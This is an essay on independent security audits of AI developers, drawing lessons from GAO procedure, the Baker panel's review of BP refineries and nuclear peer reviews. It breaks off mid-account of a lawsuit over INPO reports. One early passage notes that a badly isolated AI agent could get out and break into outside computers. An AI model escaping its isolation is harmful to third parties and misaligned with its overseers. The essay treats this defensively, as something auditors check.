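# Independent security audits of AI developers: access, the right of reply and tracked repairs

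## What an independent security audit involves

In an independent audit, people who do not answer to an organisation examine it against stated criteria. Nuclear operators, oil companies, telecoms suppliers and government departments have all undergone such audits, usually because a failure would harm outsiders who could not see how well the organisation guarded against it. The auditors read confidential files, interview staff, show the organisation a draft so that it can correct mistakes, and publish what they can. A security audit applies this method to deliberate threats such as theft, sabotage and intrusion.

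Researchers now want to extend the practice to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Access matters because, according to the paper, most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products, from which a reader can rarely tell under what conditions a company ran a test or whether it held back a bad result.

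A frontier developer has several things to protect. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so researchers have drawn up graded security levels for them. Training methods are also worth stealing, since a rival who knows them doesn't have to discover them, and an intruder who can alter the training data can damage a model without stealing anything. The developer also has to protect the documents and conversations that customers entrust to it. Security auditors are less familiar with the need to protect outside systems from the company's own agents. An agent is an AI system that acts through software, such as by running code or sending requests over a network, and a badly isolated one could break into a stranger's computer. The auditor therefore has to check whether agents can get out as well as whether intruders can get in.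 Brundage and colleagues list theft of a model or of user data under information security and harm to third parties under unintended system behaviour, though an auditor would examine many of the same network controls for both.

### How an audit differs from other examinations

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes product tests in which outsiders confirm evaluations or claims about a model's critical capabilities and the safeguards around it. A model could pass every such test while dozens of engineers kept copies of its weights on their laptops, which only an examination of the organisation would reveal.

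A security audit is mainly a search for weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone. A company earns a certification by meeting a published standard, and the certificate normally covers only the sites and systems that the company put forward. A regulator's inspector has legal powers to demand entry and penalise a breach, whereas most auditors can only report one. An accident inquiry traces a harm that has already happened back to its causes, often to named people. These categories can overlap. Some auditors have statutory powers, and an embedded assessor (an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to its internal systems) may run product tests one week and review access controls the next.

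### The audit cycle

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes the rules it follows. These rules (GAO, 2019) cover the whole audit, from the first letter to the last repair, and are a convenient guide even though a private auditor lacks most of GAO's powers.

An audit starts by setting its scope, which covers the sites, systems and risks that the auditors will examine and the criteria they will apply. GAO sends the agency a letter with the questions it means to answer and expects a first meeting within 14 days of asking for one. If the scope is too narrow, a company can formally meet its commitments without the auditors ever examining the real risk. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors be free to widen the scope during the audit, and that the report list every exclusion and the reason for it, including any refusal of access.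 Criteria are the harder problem in AI because, by their account, the field had no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set in January 2026.

GAO can demand classified files, business secrets and internal drafts without signing a nondisclosure agreement. If an agency withholds a record, the head of GAO sends a written request. If the record doesn't arrive within 20 days, GAO can report the refusal to the President and Congress. After another 20 days it can go to court, although the President or the budget director can block the lawsuit on narrow grounds. An auditor of an AI company normally depends on a contract for access. Brundage and colleagues note that developers negotiate these contracts one by one, on terms the public rarely sees, and suggest borrowing protections from other fields, such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's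 premises and under strict confidentiality terms.

Once access is settled, the auditors gather evidence. GAO sorts it into physical evidence (what the auditors inspect or observe), documents, testimony and analysis. The categories matter because auditors can use one kind of evidence to check another. If a security chief says that twelve people can copy the weights, the auditor asks for the permission list and counts the people on it.

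An audit produces a set of findings, each of which records a failure to meet a criterion and the evidence for it. For example, an auditor would report that "nine former contractors still had working accounts in March, although company policy is to close accounts within a day", rather than give the opinion that "access control is weak". The company can dispute a finding that specific, or repair the failure and prove the repair.

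Before the report is final, the organisation may correct errors of fact in a factual accuracy review. GAO does this in two stages. At an exit conference, agency officials confirm that the key facts are current, correct and complete. GAO may discuss its preliminary conclusions there but does not provide them in writing. Later, the agency receives the full draft and generally has 7 to 30 days to comment.

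Brundage and colleagues propose that the final report of an AI audit contain the scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, along with an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence the conclusions deserve given what the auditors could see. The organisation responds with a corrective action plan, which lists repairs and links each one to a finding, an owner, a deadline and a test of completion. Federal agencies have 180 days to send Congress and GAO a written statement of what they have done or plan to do about each recommendation.

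The last step is verified closure, in which a finding counts as repaired only after someone independent has checked the repair. GAO treats the agency's statement as a starting point, asks for supporting documents, and does enough of its own work to confirm that the agency is acting and, as far as possible, getting the intended result. It keeps its open recommendations in a public database, apart from those that the agency considers classified or sensitive. It also removes recommendations that changed circumstances have made irrelevant, so a closed item has not always been repaired.

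Checking can show that problems a company has marked closed are still unrepaired. Suppose auditors record 50 findings at a company, and a year later the company has marked 45 of them closed. If the auditors check 30 of the 45 and find 6 unrepaired, they have confirmed 24 repairs.

| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed closure | 45 of 50 | 90% |
| Verified closure | 24 of 50 | 48% |
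| Upper limit, if all 15 unchecked repairs are sound | 39 of 50 | 78% |

The true figure is between 48% and 78%. If the auditors drew their 30 at random, the best guess is that a fifth of the unchecked repairs have failed too, which gives 36 sound repairs, or 72%. That estimate is unreliable if the company chose the 30. The percentages also don't measure how serious the 6 failures are, and these could concern visitor badges or the servers that hold the weights.

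### Examining culture

Repair records are also evidence about culture. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats the risk of accidents. The term came from the nuclear industry after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Security culture is the equivalent for deliberate threats, where an attacker watches the defences and adapts. The two can conflict, because engineers who worry about accidents want fault reports to circulate widely, while security staff want few people to know where the weak points are.

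Auditors can't observe habits directly, so they combine several indirect methods. In confidential interviews, they ask staff what happens when a deadline conflicts with a security rule, and whether anyone who raised a concern suffered for it. The interviews must be confidential because employees who expect their boss to read the transcript will say what the boss wants to hear. Surveys reach far more people and allow comparison between sites or between managers and technicians, but researchers have checked few of the standard questionnaires against accident records, and a high score may reflect good training in what to answer. Records of overdue repairs are harder to distort. If a company's leaders call security their first priority but have let the same urgent repair slip four times, the auditor can see that they put other priorities first.

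### How much influence the audited body has

An organisation under audit always has some influence over what the public reads. The mildest form is correcting facts, but a company may present a softer description as a correction, for example by proposing to change "the system was unprotected" to "the system had a non-standard configuration". The auditor should ask for evidence of a factual error and should not change its wording just to soften a finding.

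A right of reply lets the audited body respond to the findings, before or alongside publication, without power to change the conclusions. GAO typically prints an agency's written comments in an appendix, and if the agency disagrees, the report notes the disagreement and includes GAO's position. Technical corrections sent separately are not printed, so readers can follow disputes over the conclusions but not every small change to the draft.

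The audited body may also request redactions, the removal of confidential passages before publication. GAO gives the agency more control here than at any other stage, letting it decide what is classified or sensitive even though it may have reasons besides security to want a passage removed. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redaction to arbitration. The board would get the full report, and the company could publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair.

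The power to approve publication is the strongest form of influence a company can have over an audit, and it removes much of the audit's value. If a company can suppress unfavorable reports, favorable ones lose their worth to outsiders, who cannot know how many others it withheld. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on the developers' non-public information.

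### The right of reply and its cost

People in Britain have argued for decades about how much opportunity to answer criticism is enough. The British practice of warning people before an official report criticises them is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who twice went to court without success over such criticism. Since August 2006, *The Inquiry Rules 2006* have made the practice compulsory for inquiries held under the Inquiries Act 2005. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Protocol on Warning Letters* (2025) explains that the chair may not include any explicit or significant criticism of a person in a report without first sending them a warning letter and allowing a reasonable opportunity to respond. The letter must contain the proposed criticism, the facts behind it and a reference to the evidence.

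The recipient of a warning letter can respond to a criticism but cannot veto it. In Parallel Parliament's *Maxwellisation Process Debate* (2016), a minister told the Commons that nothing in the Act or the rules obliges a chair to change a report because of a response. The Covid-19 inquiry will not tell recipients whether it has dropped or amended a criticism. The letters are confidential until publication, so the public does not see this exchange as it happens.

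Letting those criticised reply before publication is partly a matter of fairness, since a published criticism can end a career and a later reply seldom undoes the damage. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), the barristers Andrew Green and Fraser Campbell, who had reviewed the practice for the committee, argued that a proportionate process also makes a report more reliable. Of the 12 report authors who had run one and gave them evidence, 10 found it generally helpful, for instance in catching factual errors. The argument about reliability applies to companies as well as to people.

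Giving people a right of reply delays the report. Green cited evidence from Sir Robert Francis, who chaired the inquiry into failings at Mid Staffordshire hospitals, that the detailed requirements had added about six months to his work. The regulators' report on the failed bank HBOS came out 14 months late, and the committee's chair blamed the process. Green found that HBOS was the only one of the ten financial reports in his review with a seriously disproportionate delay, and he thought the fault probably lay earlier, in the gathering of evidence. The regulators had shown people the draft criticisms without the underlying documents, and then had to release 71 of them on request.

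Green and Campbell concluded that 21 days is generally enough time to respond, and that someone who has already had a fair chance to answer a criticism while the inquiry gathered evidence does not need a second chance. New Zealand's Inquiries Act 2013 works on that principle. The two barristers wanted Britain to revoke the compulsory rules, but the Covid-19 inquiry was still working under them in 2025.

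The HBOS case suggests that an auditor who wants a short reply period should put the evidence to the company early. GAO does something close to this by confirming the facts at the exit conference, before the draft goes out. It rarely extends the comment period beyond 30 days, and only after the agency has shown that it needs more time and that the extension will probably make the report more accurate. If the comments don't arrive in time, GAO can issue the report without them and explain in it why they are missing.

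## The Baker panel and BP's refineries

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) took BP's five American refineries through most of this cycle in 2006. People usually call it the Baker panel, after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. BP commissioned and paid for the work, and no statute gave the panel's expert members any power over the company.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, started up a distillation tower even though its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve were faulty. Highly flammable material escaped through a drum that vented straight into the air and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but doesn't regulate the industry, found that everyone killed had been in or around temporary trailers, some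 as close as 121 feet to the release.

The refinery had already had two fatal incidents in 2004, and a major hydrogen fire and another serious incident followed in the summer of 2005. On 17 August 2005, before finishing its investigation, the CSB urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel to examine the company's safety culture and oversight of its refineries. BP agreed the same day.

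### Who chose the members and what they could see

John Browne, BP's chief executive, appointed the panel in October 2005, as Reliable Plant reported. Its eleven members included a refinery safety specialist from a trade union, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, an MIT engineering professor, a former CSB board member and retired executives from DuPont and ConocoPhillips. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* acknowledged that BP funded the panel and called its work thorough, independent and credible.

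BP picked and paid the panel's members, which would normally raise doubts about their independence. The CSB was not a neutral judge of the panel because it had asked for it. The panel's criticism of the people who had hired it is better evidence of its independence. The panel concluded that BP had not provided effective leadership on process safety, and traced the failure to executive management and the board.

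The panel's charter barred it from assigning blame or repeating the CSB's search for the causes of the accident, and excluded general site security from the review. The members measured BP against good practice rather than the law, and said they did not intend their findings for use in court. These limits probably made it easier for BP to cooperate while victims and their families were suing it.

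The panel could not compel anyone to produce a document. BP handed over most of the more than 340,000 pages the panel and its staff reviewed, but it withheld legally privileged papers, most records about individuals, certain emails and a small number of documents it considered sensitive. In some cases it described the contents orally instead. Nobody ran a general search of the company's email. The panel had no means of challenging a claim of privilege, though it believed BP had acted in good faith. BP also gave the panel everything the company had produced for the plaintiffs in the Texas City lawsuits, which was a partial safeguard against selective disclosure.

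### Interviews, survey and site reviews

The panel concentrated on process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions in the plant, rather than personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes. BP had improved its injury rates and mistaken them for evidence that the plants were under control, but a refinery can go years without a serious fall while corrosion thins its pipes.

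The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, including 360 hourly employees and contractors and 349 managers, supervisors and professionals at the refineries. They interviewed the hourly workers with no BP or union representative in the room, promised not to share the substance of the interviews with BP, and offered anonymity. Senior refinery managers and corporate executives answered questions with a BP lawyer present. The panel thought both groups were candid, although the lawyer's presence gave the managers and executives more reason to be careful.

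The members found no existing questionnaire that suited process safety, so they wrote their own for the survey. It contained 65 statements, such as "I can report hazardous conditions without fear of negative consequences", and respondents could agree, tend to agree, tend to disagree, disagree or give no opinion. A research firm ran the survey at all five refineries over two weeks in May 2006. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 took part, or 72%. To protect anonymity, the firm did not report results for any group of fewer than 15 people.

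The answers varied widely between sites. One statement was that workers hear the results of investigations into process-related accidents and near misses.

| Refinery | Response rate | Operators who disagreed or tended to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Carson, California | 67% | 6% |
| Cherry Point, Washington | 74% | 3% |
| Texas City, Texas | 76% | 29% |
| Toledo, Ohio | 71% | 27% |
| Whiting, Indiana | 65% | 10% |

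Because the questionnaire was new, the panel could not tell whether BP's workers were more worried than those at other companies, or than they themselves had been a year earlier, but it could compare refineries and jobs with one another. The panel also set its own threshold, reasoning that a catastrophe does more harm than low morale. It said managers should pay particular attention wherever more than 25% of answers were negative. Among operators at Texas City and at Toledo, more than 25% of answers to this question were negative. The panel treated the answers as perceptions, which it then had to compare with conditions at the refineries.

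The panel hired technical consultants, who sent teams of five or six to four of the refineries for two weeks each. The teams sampled equipment and records instead of inspecting everything, and moved on once they had established a weakness, so their report is not a full list of hazards. At Texas City, where the accident had happened, the workplace safety regulator had already required an outside audit. BP asked the panel to rely on that audit instead, to avoid disrupting the site twice. The panel agreed on condition that the other auditor had unrestricted access and that its own consultants could watch and do extra work.

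At Whiting the consultants found a fault they considered an imminent hazard. A rupture disk is a thin seal that should burst at a set pressure and let gas reach a relief valve, but it may not burst when it should if pressure builds up behind it. For two years, operators had recorded excess pressure at seven of the eight disks on one tower in their quarterly logs. The consultants told the refinery at once, and BP corrected the fault and alerted its other sites. In June 2006 the consultants found that the Texas City refinery had missed a related problem despite the alert. In November Indiana's safety regulator alleged similar faults in another unit at Whiting. The panel had not checked those allegations, but it doubted that BP had found the root cause.

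### What BP could change in the report

BP had several opportunities to correct facts. During the site reviews, the consultants confirmed facts with refinery staff at the end of each day. The panel later sent BP the consultants' preliminary factual findings in writing, so that the company could start repairs before the final report. Under its charter, the panel also let BP comment on the report itself "to ensure its factual accuracy".

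BP had no veto over the report. The panel's members declared themselves "solely responsible for our report's final content", and they kept their criticism of the company's leadership. Their opening statement does not list the corrections BP requested, so readers have to trust the panel that these corrections concerned only facts. Printing BP's comments, as GAO does with an agency's, would have removed some of that doubt. BP replied publicly on 16 January 2007, the day the report came out, and promised to implement the recommendations.

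### Findings that came back

US rules required BP to audit process safety at each refinery every three years, and BP also ran internal assessments. The panel compared the old reports and found the same failures recurring from one to the next.

Browne acknowledged that at BP "there was a stubbornness around getting things done." At Carson in 2002, the auditors counted 62 pressure vessels and 650 relief valves past their inspection dates. By 2005 the number of overdue valves had fallen to 134, but the number of overdue vessels had risen to 166. Toledo had 44 overdue safety valves in 2001 and 54 in 2004. The 2001 Texas City audit listed unfinished repairs dating from 1993. In mid-2005, BP's refining business had 2,378 open action items, and almost a third of them had missed their target dates.

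Some items had been open for years, and others had been marked closed before the work was done. In 2002 auditors reported that Cherry Point had not tested the fire-water systems in two units. The refinery marked the finding as closed. When the auditors returned in 2005, they found the tests still not done and wrote that the refinery had closed the item "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". Carson had also been closing items once it had a plan for the repair. The panel praised Cherry Point's culture more than any other refinery's, and operators there gave the most favourable answers in the table above. Staff can trust their managers at a plant whose repair records are unreliable, so a survey alone would not have exposed the problem.

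BP made concerted efforts to clear backlogs of overdue inspections but did not correct what made the inspections late, so the backlogs grew again. An honest count would not have fixed this second weakness. Even if an independent checker had confirmed that every overdue inspection was done, the next audit would have repeated the finding. Verified closure therefore has to cover the cause as well as the item, which usually means checking again after some time has passed.

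The panel blamed much of this on how BP ran its audits. The auditors were almost always BP employees, had no formal training in auditing, and typically had one week for an entire refinery. Each refinery decided when a repair was complete, and nobody from outside the refinery checked until the next audit three years later. Little of the detail reached London. The head of refining and marketing heard either that a site complied or that certain things needed attention, and the formal reports he received combined the refineries' figures.

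### The ten recommendations and the monitor

The first of the panel's ten recommendations was that BP's board and executives set goals for process safety and show their commitment to them through their decisions. The panel also asked BP to build a single system for managing process risks, train everyone from executives to contractors, make each refinery's culture more open, hold managers to account through their pay, and appoint a senior full-time leader for process safety. The remaining recommendations were to measure safety performance properly, audit it better, have the board monitor progress, and become a leader in process safety.

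To replace injury rates, the panel suggested a temporary index of process incidents:

incident rate = (fires + explosions + hazardous releases + process-related injuries and deaths) × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The index gives the number of incidents per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what a hundred full-time workers put in over a year. A refinery with 12 incidents in 4 million hours would score 0.6. The index counts failures after they happen, and the panel wanted BP to add measures that give earlier warning.

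The panel's advice on auditing directly addressed the problems at Cherry Point and Carson. It recommended that people independent of the refinery verify each repair, that outside teams periodically carry out the audits, that executives hear about every missed deadline, and that the board receive reports of overdue items.

The panel also asked the board to engage an independent monitor for at least five years and to publish the monitor's annual reports on BP's progress. In May 2007 the board chose L. Duane Wilson, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007). Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips refining executive, had sat on the panel, so he already knew the refineries and what each recommendation meant, but he was also judging the success of advice he had helped to write. His client was the board, whose oversight the panel had criticised. Under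 the panel's recommendation, the monitor was entitled to technical support and resources from BP but could not order repairs or penalise delays.

### The 2009 penalties

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, was separately tracking repairs at Texas City. In September 2005 BP had agreed to pay a record $21 million over more than 300 alleged violations there, and to find and correct the remaining deficiencies by 22 September 2009.

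Workers continued to die at the refinery in the meantime, including two in 2008. OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* records that in January the top of a pressure vessel blew off and killed a BP employee, and that in October a front-end loader killed a contractor. The January death led to four serious citations under the process safety rules.

OSHA's follow-up inspection in 2009 found that BP had made improvements but had left a number of items uncorrected, as Convenience Store News' *BP Agrees to $13M Settlement With OSHA* later summarised it. At the end of October the regulator proposed penalties of $87.4 million, the largest in its history. The U.S. Department of Labor, of which OSHA is part, attributed $56.7 million of this to 270 notices of failure to abate, meaning failure to correct a known violation in the time allowed. Each notice carried $7,000 a day, and the total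 matches a charge for 30 days:

270 × $7,000 × 30 = $56.7 million

The remaining $30.7 million was for 439 new violations that OSHA classed as wilful, which concerned controls on the refinery's pressure-relief system, according to ENR's *OSHA Slaps BP With Record Fine For Not Fixing Blast Hazards*. Some of the old failures also involved pressure relief. One notice in OSHA's *Citation and Notification of Penalty* (2009) alleged that BP had never done an audit that the 2005 settlement required, to check whether individual pieces of equipment had adequate pressure relief. Without that audit, neither BP nor OSHA could know how many repairs were still needed.

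BP contested the citations before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges. In August 2010 the company agreed to pay $50.6 million for the failures to abate, which OSHA described as the entire penalty. The reduction from $56.7 million appears to result from something Labor Department lawyers found in November 2009 while preparing the case, not from a discount in the settlement. The U.S. Department of Labor (2010) noted that the case over the wilful citations was continuing.

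The two sides settled 409 of those 439 citations in July 2012, when BP agreed to pay a little over $13 million, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*. At the average penalty per citation that OSHA first proposed, those 409 would have cost BP $28.6 million, more than twice as much. BP also agreed to fix whatever it had not yet repaired.

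### Reporting without the power to punish

By the 2009 deadline, Wilson, the outside monitor, had been in the job for more than two years, and BP had announced a $1 billion improvement programme for Texas City alone. The panel had also publicly reported slow repairs at the refinery, where 8 of 29 operating units had open safety items more than two years old. BP still did not finish every required repair on time.

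The penalties don't measure the quality of Wilson's work, because he was following ten broad recommendations at five refineries, while OSHA was checking one refinery against a legal settlement that predated the panel. BP could have made real progress on training and leadership, which the panel thought essential, and still have missed hundreds of specific obligations. The penalties do show the limits of a monitor's position. He can report a late repair to the board and, through a published report, to the public, but if the directors accept the delay, he can only report it again the next year. A single notice from OSHA, by contrast, added $210,000 to the proposed penalty and required BP to respond.

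Legal power did not guarantee repairs either. In 1992 OSHA had cited the Texas City refinery because a drum similar to the one involved in the explosion vented flammable material into the air. OSHA then dropped the citation, and the refinery never connected the drum to a flare, which would have burned the gas off safely. The $50.6 million penalty may also have mattered less than its size suggests, since it was about a twentieth of what BP had already committed to improving the site. OSHA's main advantage was a dated list of obligations that it could inspect against.

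The 2010 settlement strengthened that position. OSHA had consulted the refinery's union on the terms, and could enforce them in a federal appeals court or end the agreement if BP did not act reasonably and in good faith. A panel is still better placed than an inspector to learn why deadlines keep slipping, because staff may speak less freely to someone who can fine their employer. The Baker panel got candid interviews partly by promising not to look for culprits.

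The CSB could not fine BP and had no monitor inside the company, but it kept its recommendations open until it was satisfied. Its final report on the explosion, issued in March 2007, called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. That recommendation stayed open for nine years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2016) records its closure as an "acceptable alternative action", after BP's board had added several directors with relevant backgrounds and engaged an independent refinery expert to advise its safety committee.

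## Peer reviews of nuclear power plants

The Baker panel published its assessment of BP's leadership. Nuclear power companies more often submit to peer review, in which experienced staff from other plants examine a site and report mainly to the people who run it. Supporters of this approach argue that employees speak more openly when their words won't be reported in the press or used in court.

Two systems rely on this argument to different degrees. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, sends teams to countries that invite them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, reviews its members' plants.

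### An OSART mission from invitation to report

The IAEA has sent Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) to nuclear power plants since 1982. A team compares a plant's practices with the agency's safety standards in areas such as maintenance, training, radiation protection and emergency planning. The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) stress that a mission is neither a regulatory inspection nor an audit against national rules.

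The operator asks for a mission through its national regulator or another government body 18 to 24 months ahead. The team leader usually visits the plant 12 to 18 months before the mission to agree the scope and teach the staff how the reviewers work. The plant then assesses itself against the standards and sends the team a file at least a month before the mission. If the plant reports a weakness in the file, analyses its causes and includes a plan to fix it, the team can accept it as a "self-identified issue". Managers therefore get some credit for reporting a problem before the reviewers find it.

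A plant does not choose its OSART team, whereas BP chose the members of the Baker panel. The team's leader and deputy are always IAEA staff. The other reviewers come from operators and technical organisations. They should have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field and five as a supervisor or manager in the area they review. The IAEA excludes anyone from the host country and anyone with a conflict of interest.

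The mission lasts about two and a half weeks. Reviewers read records and interview staff, but they prioritize watching people work, because a written procedure shows only what managers intended. They don't record interviewees' names, but the IAEA warns reviewers that interviews are not truly anonymous, since the plant helps arrange them, and that staff may be cautious.

At four o'clock each day, the reviewers and their counterparts at the plant go through the facts the reviewers have collected and try to agree on them. These daily checks spread the factual accuracy review over the whole mission, so a mistake rarely becomes a finding. At five o'clock the team meets to discuss its concerns. The plant's liaison officer may attend, so a plant employee can be present while the reviewers form their conclusions.

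Each issue in the report starts with one sentence that states the problem, followed by the supporting facts, the consequence for safety and the paragraph of the IAEA standards that the plant does not meet. At least one fact should concern what people or equipment did, not only what a document lacked. The team then recommends a result and lets the plant choose how to achieve it. Reviewers cannot raise an issue based on their own experience alone, so a weakness that no standard covers cannot become a formal issue.

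The operator and the regulator can comment on the draft, but the finished report is an IAEA document. The agency submits it to the state and restricts access to it for 90 days. The IAEA then lifts the restriction unless the state asks to keep it, and the guidelines set no criteria for such a request. This default favours publication, but a government can still hold back its worst reports, which makes the favourable ones weaker evidence.

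### Grading the repairs

The team returns 12 to 18 months later for four or five days, usually with a leader, a deputy and one to four of the original reviewers. Before the visit, the plant writes down the root cause of each issue, the actions it has taken and its evidence that they worked. The reviewers check these answers on site and choose from three main grades set by IAEA rules.

| Grade | What the plant has done about a recommendation |
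|---|---|
| Issue resolved | Dealt with the root cause, had management review the result, and checked that the problem does not recur |
| Satisfactory progress to date | Found the root cause and done enough to give high confidence of a solution within a reasonable time |
| Insufficient progress to date | Done nothing, or too little to expect a solution within a reasonable time |

The top grade is a stricter way to verify that a problem has been fixed than counting completed jobs. BP's refineries could not have earned it, because they cleared their overdue inspections without fixing what had caused the delays.

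The middle grade is much easier to earn. It covers long projects that nobody could have finished in 18 months, temporary fixes, and repairs too recent to judge. An IAEA analysis of the 35 follow-up missions between 2012 and 2018 found that plants had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, over 95% of the findings. A plant that had resolved only 2 of its 20 issues and made satisfactory progress on 17 others would also score 95%. The combined figure is good evidence that operators take the missions seriously, since they could have ignored them, but it doesn't show how many repairs were finished.

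An outside team does not always return to check that the remaining work is finished. The IAEA recommends another follow-up when many issues show insufficient progress, for example more than half of a list of ten or more. It can also schedule a second visit when a plant has only just begun to act on a recommendation. A plant with almost all its issues in the middle grade would normally finish the work without another check by the mission.

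The agency sometimes names the unfinished work in public. After a follow-up at the Russian operator Rosenergoatom, reviewers said two findings from 2018 needed more time, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosenergoatom improves operational safety, says IAEA*. One was about eliminating severe injuries and deaths, and the other was about the company's guidelines for managing a severe accident. Outsiders could ask Rosenergoatom about either finding a year later, which they couldn't do if the agency published only a percentage.

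### Physical protection

OSART teams do not review security, except where a safety measure might weaken security or a security measure might weaken safety. The IAEA has a separate service for protection against theft and sabotage, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which also depends on an invitation. The agency's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) date the service to 1995. According to the Stanley Center's *Making the IAEA IPPAS General and Sustainable* (2019), the agency describes an IPPAS mission as an assessment and an exchange of experience, not as an audit against set standards.

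A mission takes ten days to two weeks and can cover a whole country's arrangements or a single site. The team has a leader and three or more specialists. The IAEA carried out about five missions a year between 2005 and 2010. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the hundredth mission went to Zambia, where the team examined the security of radioactive material.

About two months after the visit, the host government receives a report that the IAEA (2016) treats as "Highly Confidential" and shares with nobody else. The public gets a press release. Since 2016 the IAEA has also kept a database of good practices from the missions, which it shares with other security specialists if the host agrees, so a country can learn what others do well but not where they are weak. A state may ask for training or a follow-up mission, but outsiders cannot tell how many weaknesses it has repaired.

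Belarus has had both an OSART and an IPPAS mission at its Ostrovets plant. World Nuclear News' *International team notes improvements at Ostrovets* reported that, after the OSART follow-up, the IAEA announced that the operator had fully resolved several findings from 2019 and encouraged it to complete the remaining actions. The IPPAS team looked at the plant's physical protection and at computer security in nuclear facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and its detailed findings went to the government.

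Secrecy has a different purpose here, because a published list of gaps in a fence would help a thief however frank the guards had been with the reviewers. That reason for secrecy weakens once the operator has closed the gaps. But a promise of secrecy made to encourage staff to be candid has to last, because they will remember at the next review whether the reviewers kept it.

### Why American utilities let rivals inspect them

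INPO periodically evaluates every American nuclear plant and the corporate departments that support it. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, lists these evaluations as one of INPO's four main programmes. The others are accrediting training, analysing events at plants and giving members practical help. INPO has an advisory council of 9 to 15 people from outside its membership, but the industry oversees the institute.

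GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* found that the criteria used by INPO, the industry's own reviewer, were broader than the NRC's regulations and called for performance above the legal minimum. INPO can ask its members for excellence because it isn't threatening to fine them, whereas a regulator has to defend each requirement against companies that may challenge it.

INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare. They must attend a meeting on the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants explain their problems and plans to their peers, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive who had watched INPO for many years said that their peers challenge these executives about what they have done and what results they have seen. A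 chief executive can dismiss a consultant's criticism as ignorant of the business more easily than criticism from twenty people who run the same kind of plant.

Insurance premiums add to the pressure. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has reportedly taken the ratings into account in setting them, so a bad evaluation can cost a company money even if no outsider hears of it. Premiums probably matter less than the cost of a long shutdown, but a company pays them every year and may never have a long shutdown.

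In his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees explained why companies accepted all this. After Three Mile Island, utilities that had nothing to do with the accident faced new regulations and a hostile public. They could all have lost their plants if another accident had happened anywhere, so each had a stake in how well the worst operator was run. The NRC gives the same motive, saying the industry realised that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

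This shared risk only partly explains why the arrangement lasted, because a utility could have benefited from the others' work without contributing. The mandatory meetings, the insurance and the NRC's power to punish a company that ignored its peers made that harder. Most American utilities also had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so a neighbour that learned how they maintained their pumps could not use the knowledge to take their customers.

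### What secrecy is supposed to buy

The argument for keeping reports confidential is that reviewers have only a few weeks on site and depend on employees to point out problems. Employees and managers who expect the report to be published will worry about lawsuits, penalties and headlines, so they will volunteer less. Reviewers who promise confidentiality hear more, write blunter reports and give the plant a better list of things to repair.

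The steps about frankness are plausible, but they don't show that the whole report must stay secret. The Baker panel promised hourly workers anonymity and then published its conclusions. OSART reviewers also leave out names, and plants keep inviting them even though the reports become public by default. An operator or maintenance worker mostly needs protection from the boss, and a published report can provide that by leaving out names. Executives have more to fear from publication, because they are responsible for the company's failures.

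The last step is the weakest, because a blunt private report improves safety only if somebody makes the company act on it. INPO relies on pressure from chief executives and an insurer rather than from the public. They know far more about nuclear plants than the public does, but they also share an interest in protecting the industry's reputation.

### The lawsuit over INPO's reports

A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for INPO's reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request documents from federal agencies. Cowen recounts in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that INPO had given the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request under Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information.

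A district court ruled for the NRC, and an appeals court reversed the decision. INPO then joined the case, and the district court ruled for the NRC again, finding among other things that disclosure would harm the government's interest in INPO's cooperation. A panel of three appeals judges, whose decision would normally be final, reversed that ruling too, but the appeals court then agreed to rehear the case with its full bench.

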